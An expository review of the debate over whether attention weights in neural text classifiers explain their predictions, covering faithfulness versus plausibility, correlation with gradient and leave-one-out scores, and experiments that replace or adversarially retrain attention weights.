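# Attention weights as explanations of neural classifier decisions, and training methods that tie them to causal importance

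## How attention works in a classifier and what a faithful explanation requires

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process text. It assigns each position in the input a non-negative attention weight. The weights sum to 1, and the network uses them to average the vectors it has computed for those positions into a single vector. A text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, then bases its prediction on this average. Because each word has its own weight, people can highlight the heavily weighted words in a review, and many have taken these words to be the reasons for the prediction. Since 2019, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have debated whether that interpretation is right.

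Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because the network computes them anyway, while most rival explanations need extra runs of the network or a separate tool. But the weights can still be misleading, and to judge them we need to know how they enter the calculation.

### From word vectors to a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard design. The classifier looks up each of the T words of a text in a table of word vectors. An encoder turns these vectors into hidden states h_1, …, h_T, one vector of m numbers per position. Their main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction, so h_t can carry information from any word in the text. For contrast, they also use an encoder that passes each word vector separately through one small layer, so h_t depends only on word t.

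The attention layer then compares each hidden state with a query vector q and produces a score s_t. In question answering, q represents the question. A plain classification task has no question, and the classifiers in Serrano and Smith (2019), *Is Attention Interpretable?*, use a learned vector that stays the same for every text. Two formulas for the score are common. Additive attention computes

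s_t = uᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂q),

where training sets the vector u and the matrices W₁ and W₂. Scaled dot-product attention, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer architecture, computes

s_t = (h_t · q) / √m.

A dot product adds up m terms, so its typical size grows with m. Without the divisor, dot-product attention does worse than additive attention when m is large. The choice between them seems to matter little for explanation, since Jain and Wallace got broadly comparable results with both.

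A softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T)).

Each weight therefore depends on the scores of all the other words as well as its own. The layer's output is the weighted sum h_α = α_1h_1 + … + α_Th_T, and the prediction is ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where θ holds the parameters of the output layer and σ converts its result, the logit, into a probability. Because the output layer is linear, one can take the logit apart (leaving out any constant term):

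logit = α_1v_1 + … + α_Tv_T, with v_t = θ · h_t.

Here v_t is the contribution that position t would make if it had all the attention, and α_t v_t is what it actually adds. A heatmap shows only α_t, so a word can have a large weight and still add nothing to the logit if its v_t is zero.

Transformer classifiers are harder to interpret because they stack many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates attention-based explanation with a heatmap from BERT, a Transformer with 12 layers. The heatmap shows the second-to-last layer's attention weights from a special token that stands for the whole text, averaged over the heads. Using another layer would produce a different heatmap for the same prediction.

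### How heatmaps came to be read as reasons

Attention came from machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the network compute a new weighted sum of the source hidden states for each word it produced. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. They also plotted the weights as greyscale grids, and the word alignments looked right. In one grid, the French "zone" lined up with the English "Area", even though "zone" comes first in its phrase and "Area" comes last.

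They describe the weights in two ways, and people later disagreed about the step from the first to the second. When they describe the model, they say a weight reflects the importance of a hidden state, which holds information about the whole sentence with a focus on the words near its position. When they discuss the plots, they say the weights show which positions in the source sentence mattered more. This shift is fairly harmless in translation, because a bilingual reader can check the grid against the two sentences. Readers can't check a classifier this way, because no word of a review is the translation of "negative".

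Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, extended attention to whole documents, with one layer over words and another over sentences, and presented visualizations of the layers as evidence of what the classifier selects. In the same year, Li and colleagues wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", which Jain and Wallace quote as the common view. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) write in *Staying True to Your Word* that this view assumes the weight on position t faithfully measures how important the input word at t was for the decision. They add that with a recurrent encoder, the weight belongs to the word in its context rather than to the word alone.

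### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping these properties separate, and two extreme cases from Lyu and colleagues show why. A list of every parameter in the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Readers would find an explanation entirely plausible if it repeated their own account of which words would sway them, even though it would have nothing to do with the network.

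An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes is the program's actual reasoning. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would show how the system reached its decision. User performance and human approval therefore can't establish faithfulness. Correct labels can't either, because a faithful explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

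The distinction is easy to overlook. Tutek and Šnajder define faithfulness much as above, but make it concrete by supposing an oracle that labels each word in a text as relevant or irrelevant according to a human reader's judgement. A classifier that relied on a stray punctuation mark would fail that test even if its attention weights accurately reflected that reliance.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness. They use substitute criteria, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions, all of them disputable. The first is that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms return identical lists through different steps. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, but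 a network might recognise one cat by its body and a nearly identical cat by its ears. The third, which heatmaps rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and the phrase "not good" casts doubt on it because the effect of "good" depends on "not".

They argue that a heatmap loses some of the model's reasoning by compressing it, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restate it as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. This version is more helpful for attention because one can test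 causal claims by intervening.

### Measures of importance

Measuring how important a word was requires first specifying what to change and what to hold fixed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method depends on choices like these, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers studying attention repeatedly use four kinds of intervention.

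A gradient score is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the input for a single word. Jain and Wallace take the absolute value of this derivative and hold the attention weights fixed, reasoning that the score should take as given the weights shown in the heatmap. A gradient measures how responsive the output is to a feature, which differs from how much the feature contributed. As Lyu and colleagues explain, in a linear model with output w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, the gradient for feature i is w_i and its contribution is w_ix_i. Similarly, in an attention layer with fixed weights, the derivative of the logit with respect to v_t is α_t, so the attention weight measures responsiveness, and the contribution is α_tv_t.

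A leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting word t and rerunning the network. More generally, input removal means deleting or masking any number of words before the encoder processes them, so every hidden state and attention weight can change.

Attention erasure happens later in the network. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, and leave the hidden states unchanged. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the output layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. Working at the attention layer separates its effect from the encoder's, and they call this test a low bar. It checks whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, but not whether each hidden state still represents its word.

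One also needs a way of measuring the resulting change. The bluntest is the decision flip, a change in the predicted class. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities; with two classes it equals the change in the probability of either one. For comparing whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

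which is zero when p and q are identical and infinite when q gives zero to something to which p gives weight. Swapping p and q changes the result, so one has to state the direction. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average M = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖M) + ½ KL(q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between two distributions cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when no outcome has positive probability under both. Jain and Wallace use it to compare attention distributions, while Serrano and Smith use it to compare predictions.

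Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

None of these scores is ground truth about the model. Lyu and colleagues point out that anyone who grades an explanation by removing words in effect treats leave-one-out as the correct explanation. Removing words can also leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

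### A three-word example

Take the review "a dull film" and a classifier with no encoder, so that each hidden state is simply the vector of its own word. Let the attention weights be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let the contributions v_t to the logit of the positive class be 0, −3 and −0.5. The logit is

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −1.65,

which gives a probability of about 0.161 that the review is positive. The classifier predicts "negative".

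When "dull" is removed, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to 0.4 and 0.6, because each word's score depends on that word alone. The logit becomes −0.3 and the probability about 0.426, a change of 0.264. In this model, deleting a word from the input is the same as erasing its attention weight and rescaling the others. The table gives the results for all three words. It also gives the gradient score, calculated on the assumption that v_t is proportional to the word's input, and the change in probability when the weight is set to zero without rescaling.

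| Word | Attention weight | Contribution v_t | Change on removal, rescaled | Gradient score | Change on zeroing, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.5 | −3 | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.301 |
| film | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Every column of importance scores ranks "dull" first, "film" second and "a" last. The attention weights give the same order, so τ is 1 throughout and the heatmap ranks the words correctly. But the sizes of the scores vary with the intervention. The importance of "a", for example, is either 0.048 or 0. If only decision flips count, all three words score 0, because no single removal raises the probability above 0.5.

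Why should "a" matter at all when its contribution is zero? Removing it hands its share of the attention to the other two words, which are negative. In general, removing word t and rescaling changes the logit by

α_t / (1 − α_t) × (logit − v_t).

A word's effect thus depends on its weight and on how far its contribution is from the weighted average of all the contributions. This explains the row for "film". Its contribution is negative, but removing it makes the review look even more negative, because −0.5 is milder than the average of −1.65.

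The attention weights rank the words in the same order as the removal scores, but the proportions differ. Divided by their sum, the three removal scores are 0.131, 0.717 and 0.152, which is considerably more concentrated on "dull" than the attention weights are. The KL divergence is about 0.100 with these normalized scores as p and the attention weights as q, and about 0.108 with the two swapped. Kendall's τ is also sensitive to the order of close scores. It would have been 0.33 instead of 1 if the scores of "film" and "a" had been in the opposite order, even though "dull" would have been just as dominant.

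### The dispute over real models

The example worked because each weight belonged to a single word and the largest weight fell on the word with the most extreme contribution. When an encoder mixes information between positions, a weight no longer belongs to a single word. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it does not ensure that the largest weight falls on the word with the most extreme contribution. The dispute began when Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent classifiers correlate only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

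In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed only papers that build on Jain and Wallace's paper and on Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply from the same year. They found that groups of researchers often did not cite one another and mostly tested their claims on one or two tasks, with different word vectors and different networks around the attention layer. These differences alone may explain some of the disagreement. For instance, work in the survey suggests that attention does worse as an explanation when the input is a single text than when the task involves a pair of texts or a translation. Bibal and colleagues also observe that researchers generally check the faithfulness of attention against gradients and similar tools, although those tools can mislead too, and they consider how to evaluate faithfulness an open question.

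The survey reports that Grimsley and colleagues raise a more radical objection. They argue that one cannot isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network, so causal tests of attention must fail by design. This seems too strong. The objection is a reason to doubt that attention weights alone cause a prediction, but an experiment that changes one named quantity and holds the others fixed still has a definite result, which can contradict a heatmap.

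For networks that do not behave as intended, Bibal and colleagues see promise in training attention to match words that people have marked as relevant. This should make heatmaps more plausible almost by construction, but it takes a separate test to show whether they are faithful. A more direct way to pursue faithfulness is to train the attention weights towards importance scores measured on a model.

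In the three-word classifier, removing the word with the most attention changes the prediction most. When does this also hold in real models, which process long texts and use encoders that combine information from different words? Where it doesn't hold, can training restore it?

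## Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores

If attention weights rank words by importance, other measures of importance should put the words in roughly the same order. Jain and Wallace tested this on ten English datasets. Seven have two classes: sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may report side effects of drugs, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), business or world news (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one labelled for diabetes and the other for acute or chronic anaemia. Two are for question answering, one about CNN articles and the other about short artificial stories (bAbI). The last, SNLI, is for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

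Their main model was small, with one bidirectional LSTM layer of 128 units (30 for bAbI) and one attention layer. For each word in a test text, they computed a gradient score, with the attention weights frozen, and a leave-one-out score, which was the total variation distance between the model's outputs with and without the word. They then computed Kendall's τ between the text's attention weights and each set of scores, and averaged each correlation over the test set.

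A word can affect the prediction by changing how much attention other words receive. Gradients computed with the attention weights frozen miss this effect, but leave-one-out scores include it because the model recomputes its attention weights after each deletion. The two scores gave similar results, so freezing the weights probably does not explain the low correlations.

The table gives mean values of τ, with a range where the classes or subtasks differ. The last column is the share of texts with a statistically significant correlation between attention and gradients in the recurrent model.

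| Dataset | Average words | Gradients, recurrent | Gradients, averaging | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 | 58–59% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 | 99–100% |
| Drug tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 | 74–77% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 | 31–48% |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 | 81–93% |
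| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 | 100% |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 99% |
| bAbI | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 | 46–93% |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 | 46–57% |

A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. For the recurrent model on 20 Newsgroups, the share is 54 to 57%, barely above chance. For the averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, it is 82 to 91% on the classification tasks, where the encoder predicts about as well as the recurrent model. The encoder is much worse at answering questions, so its high figures for bAbI come from models that perform poorly.

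Gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other more than either agrees with attention on every dataset except SNLI. On average, the τ between them is more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients.

The result for 20 Newsgroups is the most striking, but it may be the least informative. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) retrained the recurrent classifiers with equal weights on all words. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. A classifier that hardly needs attention can perform well without putting it on the important words. This can't fully explain the result, though, because F1 fell just as little on AG News (from 0.964 to 0.960), yet the correlations there are about as high as those for SST.

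### Significance and document length

A significant correlation here is one that would be unlikely if the two rankings were unrelated. It need not be strong. For unrelated rankings of n words, τ has a standard deviation of about

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

which shrinks as n grows. At the conventional 5% level, a 19-word sentence needs a τ of about 0.33 to count as significant, a 179-word review about 0.10, and a 2,188-word discharge summary only about 0.03. This is why nearly every IMDB review passes and only three in five SST sentences do, although the average correlation is slightly higher on SST. Jain and Wallace draw the same lesson from their last column: the correlation usually exists, but it is weak.

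Agreement also varies more among short texts. The standard deviation of τ across SST sentences is about 0.2 around an average of 0.4, so attention and gradients agree well on many sentences and hardly at all on many others.

### Are gradients and leave-one-out scores a fair standard?

Low correlations count against attention only if the other scores deserve some trust. Jain and Wallace argue that each of their two scores has a clear meaning in terms of the model, and that a consistently poor match with both "ought to give pause to practitioners", though they do not present either score as ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and challenged only the other experiments, in which Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights.

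Gradients and leave-one-out scores both have known faults. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word may not change the classifier's output, because the other is still there. Both words then get low leave-one-out scores, even though together they determine the output.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless defends leave-one-out as the reference. Leave-one-out depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Some rivals lack this property, including a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. But the paper's results also show the limits of deleting one word at a time. The researchers removed tokens from IMDB reviews in blocks of 16,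 and compared the effect of removing the blocks ranked most important first with that of removing the least important first. A good ranking produces a wide gap between the two, and leave-one-out scores produced a gap of 3.14, against 6.36 and 6.75 for two versions of LRP.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) gives some reason for caution about gradients. It compares them with the measured causal importance of 20 components inside a Transformer. The rank correlation was 0.72 when the task was to reverse a sequence and 0.27 when it was to sort one. These components are parts of a network, not words in a text, so the result bears on the 2019 experiment only by analogy.

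Researchers also disagree about whether there is one correct ranking. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. That follows only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement is informative only between methods that make the same choices, for example about what replaces a missing word. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, which makes some disagreement unavoidable.

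Sarpong and Commey seem to have the stronger argument, because gradients, leave-one-out scores and attention weights are three different quantities. The 2019 correlations are good evidence that people can't use an attention weight in place of a gradient or a leave-one-out score, but weaker evidence that attention is unfaithful in every sense, since the weights might still rank the hidden states correctly.

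### Words that hardly matter

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. If ten words decide the label of a 1,858-word discharge summary, about 99% of the pairs contain none of them, so τ mostly reflects the order of words that a reader would ignore in a heatmap.

Jukić and colleagues use the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to illustrate the problem. Two imaginary methods both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 in one and 0.80 in the other. The other six words get scores from 0.01 to 0.06, but the two methods rank them in opposite orders. Most readers would say the methods agree, yet Kendall's τ is −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

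Jain and Wallace concede that noise from irrelevant words may lower τ, but they doubt that it explains their results. The same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, as well as the correlations for the averaging encoder, yet these are all higher.

These replies are weaker than they look. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in an input word, so they may agree even about words with tiny effects. In the averaging encoder, a word's attention weight is a factor in both its gradient and the effect of removing it, which helps the three rankings match even for unimportant words. Neither comparison shows how well a recurrent model's attention picks out the few words that matter most.

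The diabetes data suggest that the worry is real. According to Jain and Wallace, a few words reliably indicate diabetes, and shuffling the attention weights greatly changes the predictions for diabetic patients. Attention therefore matters for these patients' notes, yet its mean τ with gradients is 0.38 there, lower than the 0.47 for notes on patients without diabetes.

Jukić and colleagues recommend using Pearson's r instead of τ. They applied several attribution methods to the same kind of recurrent model, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. On IMDB, the agreement between these two methods was 0.28 by τ and 0.60 by r. However, one very large score can dominate r, so two methods that both give one word a very large score may look alike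 even if they disagree about the rest. Switching to r also does not seem to make attention agree better with other methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods and got similar results with both measures.

Another remedy is to compare only the top k words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might agree well with the other scores on those words, but they saw no obvious way to choose k. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that a small k can leave out important words. A large k inflates agreement, since any two methods agree perfectly on the top 20 words of a 20-word sentence. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found that plain gradients and methods that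 alter the input agreed best on most measures when k was fixed, but that this advantage disappeared when k could vary from sentence to sentence.

### How much agreement to expect

How high the correlation should be is, in Jain and Wallace's words, "an admittedly subjective question". A reasonable yardstick is how well accepted methods agree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Order in the Court*, using Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and two forms of SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. SHAP estimates a word's average contribution across many combinations of the other words. The researchers applied all five methods to 500 test texts from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs.

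For a recurrent classifier like the one from 2019, the mean τ among the five methods was 0.43, excluding pairs in which one method derives from the other. Attention's mean τ with the five was 0.18, so it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, as Jain and Wallace had found.

Neely and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Because a Transformer has many layers of attention, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace each weight back to the input. Rollout's mean τ with the five methods was 0.17, almost the same as before, but the five methods' agreement with one another fell to 0.11. Even the two forms of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of 0.04 with each other on the SST sentences. If weak agreement counts against attention in this model, it also counts against the other five methods.

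Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation, since several different rankings may be equally faithful. In their 2022 paper, they add the example of an SST sentence for which most of the methods highlight roughly the same words, although the average τ is 0.01. They also suggest asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

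No fixed value of τ can serve as a pass mark, because τ differs widely even between similar experiments. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on a recurrent SST classifier, Neely and colleagues report a τ of 0.87, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.35. The two groups used the same model design but different pretrained word vectors, and Neely and colleagues sampled the test set while Jukić and colleagues used all of it. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and for recurrent classifiers they are unfavorable to attention.

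### Newer Transformer classifiers

The 2019 figures are for small recurrent models and can't be assumed to hold for Transformers, because the reference scores for Transformers differ so much from one another. More recent comparisons are few, and they mostly test quantities derived from attention instead of raw weights.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 words that each of five methods ranked highest on a Transformer with about 400 million parameters. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words in both, was 0.27, or eight to nine shared words. One method, which multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, overlapped with the other four about as much (0.26 on average) as they did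 with one another (0.27). The evidence is thin because it comes from five abstracts, one per category, which the researchers chose for their clear medical vocabulary.

You et al. ran a larger-scale comparison using BERT models trained on SST and IMDB. Attention rollout had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores, with a Pearson's r of 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. Integrated Gradients did no better, at −0.05 and 0.00. A version of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the vectors they average did best, at 0.52 and 0.26. A version that also gives credit to the weights reached 0.22 and 0.25. You et al. acknowledge that masking words to compute leave-one-out scores carries the usual risk of creating unnatural inputs.

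## Replacing attention weights while keeping the prediction

Another way to test a heatmap is to give the model different attention weights and see whether its prediction changes. In Jain and Wallace's opening example, a recurrent classifier put a large weight on "waste" in a scathing film review and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They then moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", without changing the rest of the network, and the probability was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word is misleading as an explanation.

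Saying that a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words implies that it would have predicted something else if it had attended to others. By this argument, if very different weights produce the same output, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

### How far the weights can move

In a two-class model, the output depends on the attention weights only through one number, the logit α_1v_1 + … + α_Tv_T. New weights leave the output unchanged if they sum to 1 and give the same logit. These two conditions are two equations in T unknowns, so the weights can vary in T − 2 independent directions, or 177 for an IMDB review of average length.

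The contributions v_t determine how far the weights can move in those directions. In the three-word review "a dull film", with contributions of 0, −3 and −0.5, the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gave a logit of −1.65. The weights 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give the same logit, and so do 0, 0.46 and 0.54, which make "film" the most heavily weighted word. The JS divergence between these two alternatives is about 0.35, half the maximum. But "dull" keeps roughly half of the attention in every solution, because no other word has a contribution below −1.65. In a longer text where many positions have contributions close to the logit, the attention could go to almost any of them.

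### Shuffling the weights

In their simpler test, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once on each test text, kept its hidden states, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times. After each shuffle, they measured the total variation distance between the new output and the original one. They then took the median of the 100 distances, which was 0.006 for the "waste" review.

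Shuffling nearly equal attention weights changes the prediction little in any model, so they plotted each text's median change in prediction against its largest original weight. Shuffling should change the prediction more when one weight dominates, because that weight will almost always move to another word. Yet many texts with a dominant weight had small median changes.

The clearest exception was the positive class in the diabetes data. Jain and Wallace conjecture that the predicted probability drops when the model attends too little to the few words that reliably signal diabetes. It makes sense that discharge summaries of patients without diabetes did not show the same effect, because they lack those words and so have nothing in particular for the model to attend to. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the question-answering model for CNN articles, which has many possible answers, was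 also hard to manipulate by shuffling attention weights.

### Searching for distant weights

The other test looks for the most different weights that still give nearly the same output. For a text with original weights α̂, Jain and Wallace search for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

Σ_i JS(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} JS(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾),

provided that each keeps the output within a total variation distance ε of the original. The left-hand sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the right-hand sum rewards variety among the alternatives. They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the larger number of possible answers makes the distance more sensitive. In practice they used gradient-based optimisation with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε, and recorded the largest JS divergence among the alternatives that stayed within it.

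For many texts, this divergence came close to its maximum of about 0.69, meaning almost all of the attention had moved to words that had little weight before. Attention dominated by one word was only slightly harder to move. The paper's appendix prints examples from eight datasets. It gives the change in output for seven of them, which is between 0.001 and 0.006. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, with low divergences, while negative cases had high ones.

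The limit of 0.01 is stricter for some texts than for others. If the original probability is 0.99, any logit above about 3.9 keeps the output within the limit. If the probability is 0.5, the logit can move by only 0.04. Part of the room that the search found for changing the attention weights may therefore come from confident predictions, where the sigmoid function is almost flat and large changes in the logit barely change the probability.

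### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that an attention distribution "is not a primitive", because a trained component computes the weights, and its parameters were learned together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. A single set of parameters might not produce all of those weights, so they had not found an adversarial model. Ju and colleagues, whose paper Bibal and colleagues discuss, say that a network with such weights isn't even a trained model.

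Despite this objection, the replacement experiments are a sound test of whether the output depends on the attention weights when the hidden states stay fixed. Causal tests often put a system into a state it would not reach by itself, and attention erasure does too. But the experiments don't establish that the adversarial heatmap is as good an explanation as the original, because no model produced it. Jain and Wallace partly concede this when they acknowledge that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's attention component.

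Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". For an average IMDB review, a two-class model combines 179 terms into a single number, so unsurprisingly other weights can reach the same total. The three-word classifier supports their objection. Its attention weights rank the words in the same order as all the importance scores, yet a heatmap with "film" on top gives exactly the same output. A strict uniqueness test would reject the original weights even though they rank the words correctly, so failing the test shows only that the output does not determine the weights.

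Jain answered these objections, and Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) reviewed the exchange together in the talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. Jain accepts that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention shows which of them the model used. Jain also accepts that the attention component matters more than any single heatmap, but wonders why researchers then print heatmaps for a handful of examples. The question about causes is harder to answer. People who look at a heatmap usually want to know what this model relied on, and they can't learn that from a list of words that could have supported the prediction.

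Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace look for different explanations of the same decision on a single input. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that models which make the same predictions reason the same way. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a proper counterexample is a second trained model that predicts like the original across the whole dataset but produces different heatmaps.

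### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on recurrent classifiers for the two-class datasets. They first checked whether each task needs attention at all, by retraining the classifiers with equal attention weights on all positions. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, and hardly changed on the two news datasets. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests but kept SST as a borderline case.

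This is a reasonable way to choose test cases, but it slightly favors attention. People who print heatmaps for a news classifier rarely check first whether equal weights would have worked as well, and those heatmaps can still mislead them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random seeds, which set its starting parameters, and measured how much the attention weights varied. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for negative diabetes cases, which makes the large divergences Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. This variation is also a reason to distrust the attention heatmaps for those cases, because if a new seed changes a heatmap while the prediction stays the same, the heatmap partly reflects chance. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge that high variation between seeds can count against attention as an explanation.

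### Training a whole adversarial model

To meet their own standard for a counterexample, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to copy the original's outputs while attending elsewhere. For each text, the loss is

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a‖α_b),

where TVD is total variation distance, b stands for the original model and a for the new one. Raising λ puts more pressure on the attention weights to differ. Because one set of parameters has to serve every text, the new model has much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search.

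The table gives F1 on the test set, followed by the mean JS divergence from the original attention weights. The third column shows the setting with the best F1 among those with a mean divergence above 0.4, for which λ lies between 0.0002 and 0.0008.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | Best with JS above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.646 | 0.643 / 0.693 |
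| Anaemia | 0.936 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.576 | 0.872 / 0.693 |
| IMDB | 0.906 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.615 | 0.885 / 0.691 |
| SST | 0.816 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.623 | 0.821 / 0.624 |

In the main IMDB result, F1 is 0.906 at a divergence of 0.405. Another IMDB result is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation, because F1 is still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, nearly nine-tenths of the maximum. A complete, trained model can thus classify film reviews as well as the original while attending mostly to other words. On SST, the divergence can rise slightly further with no clear loss in performance.

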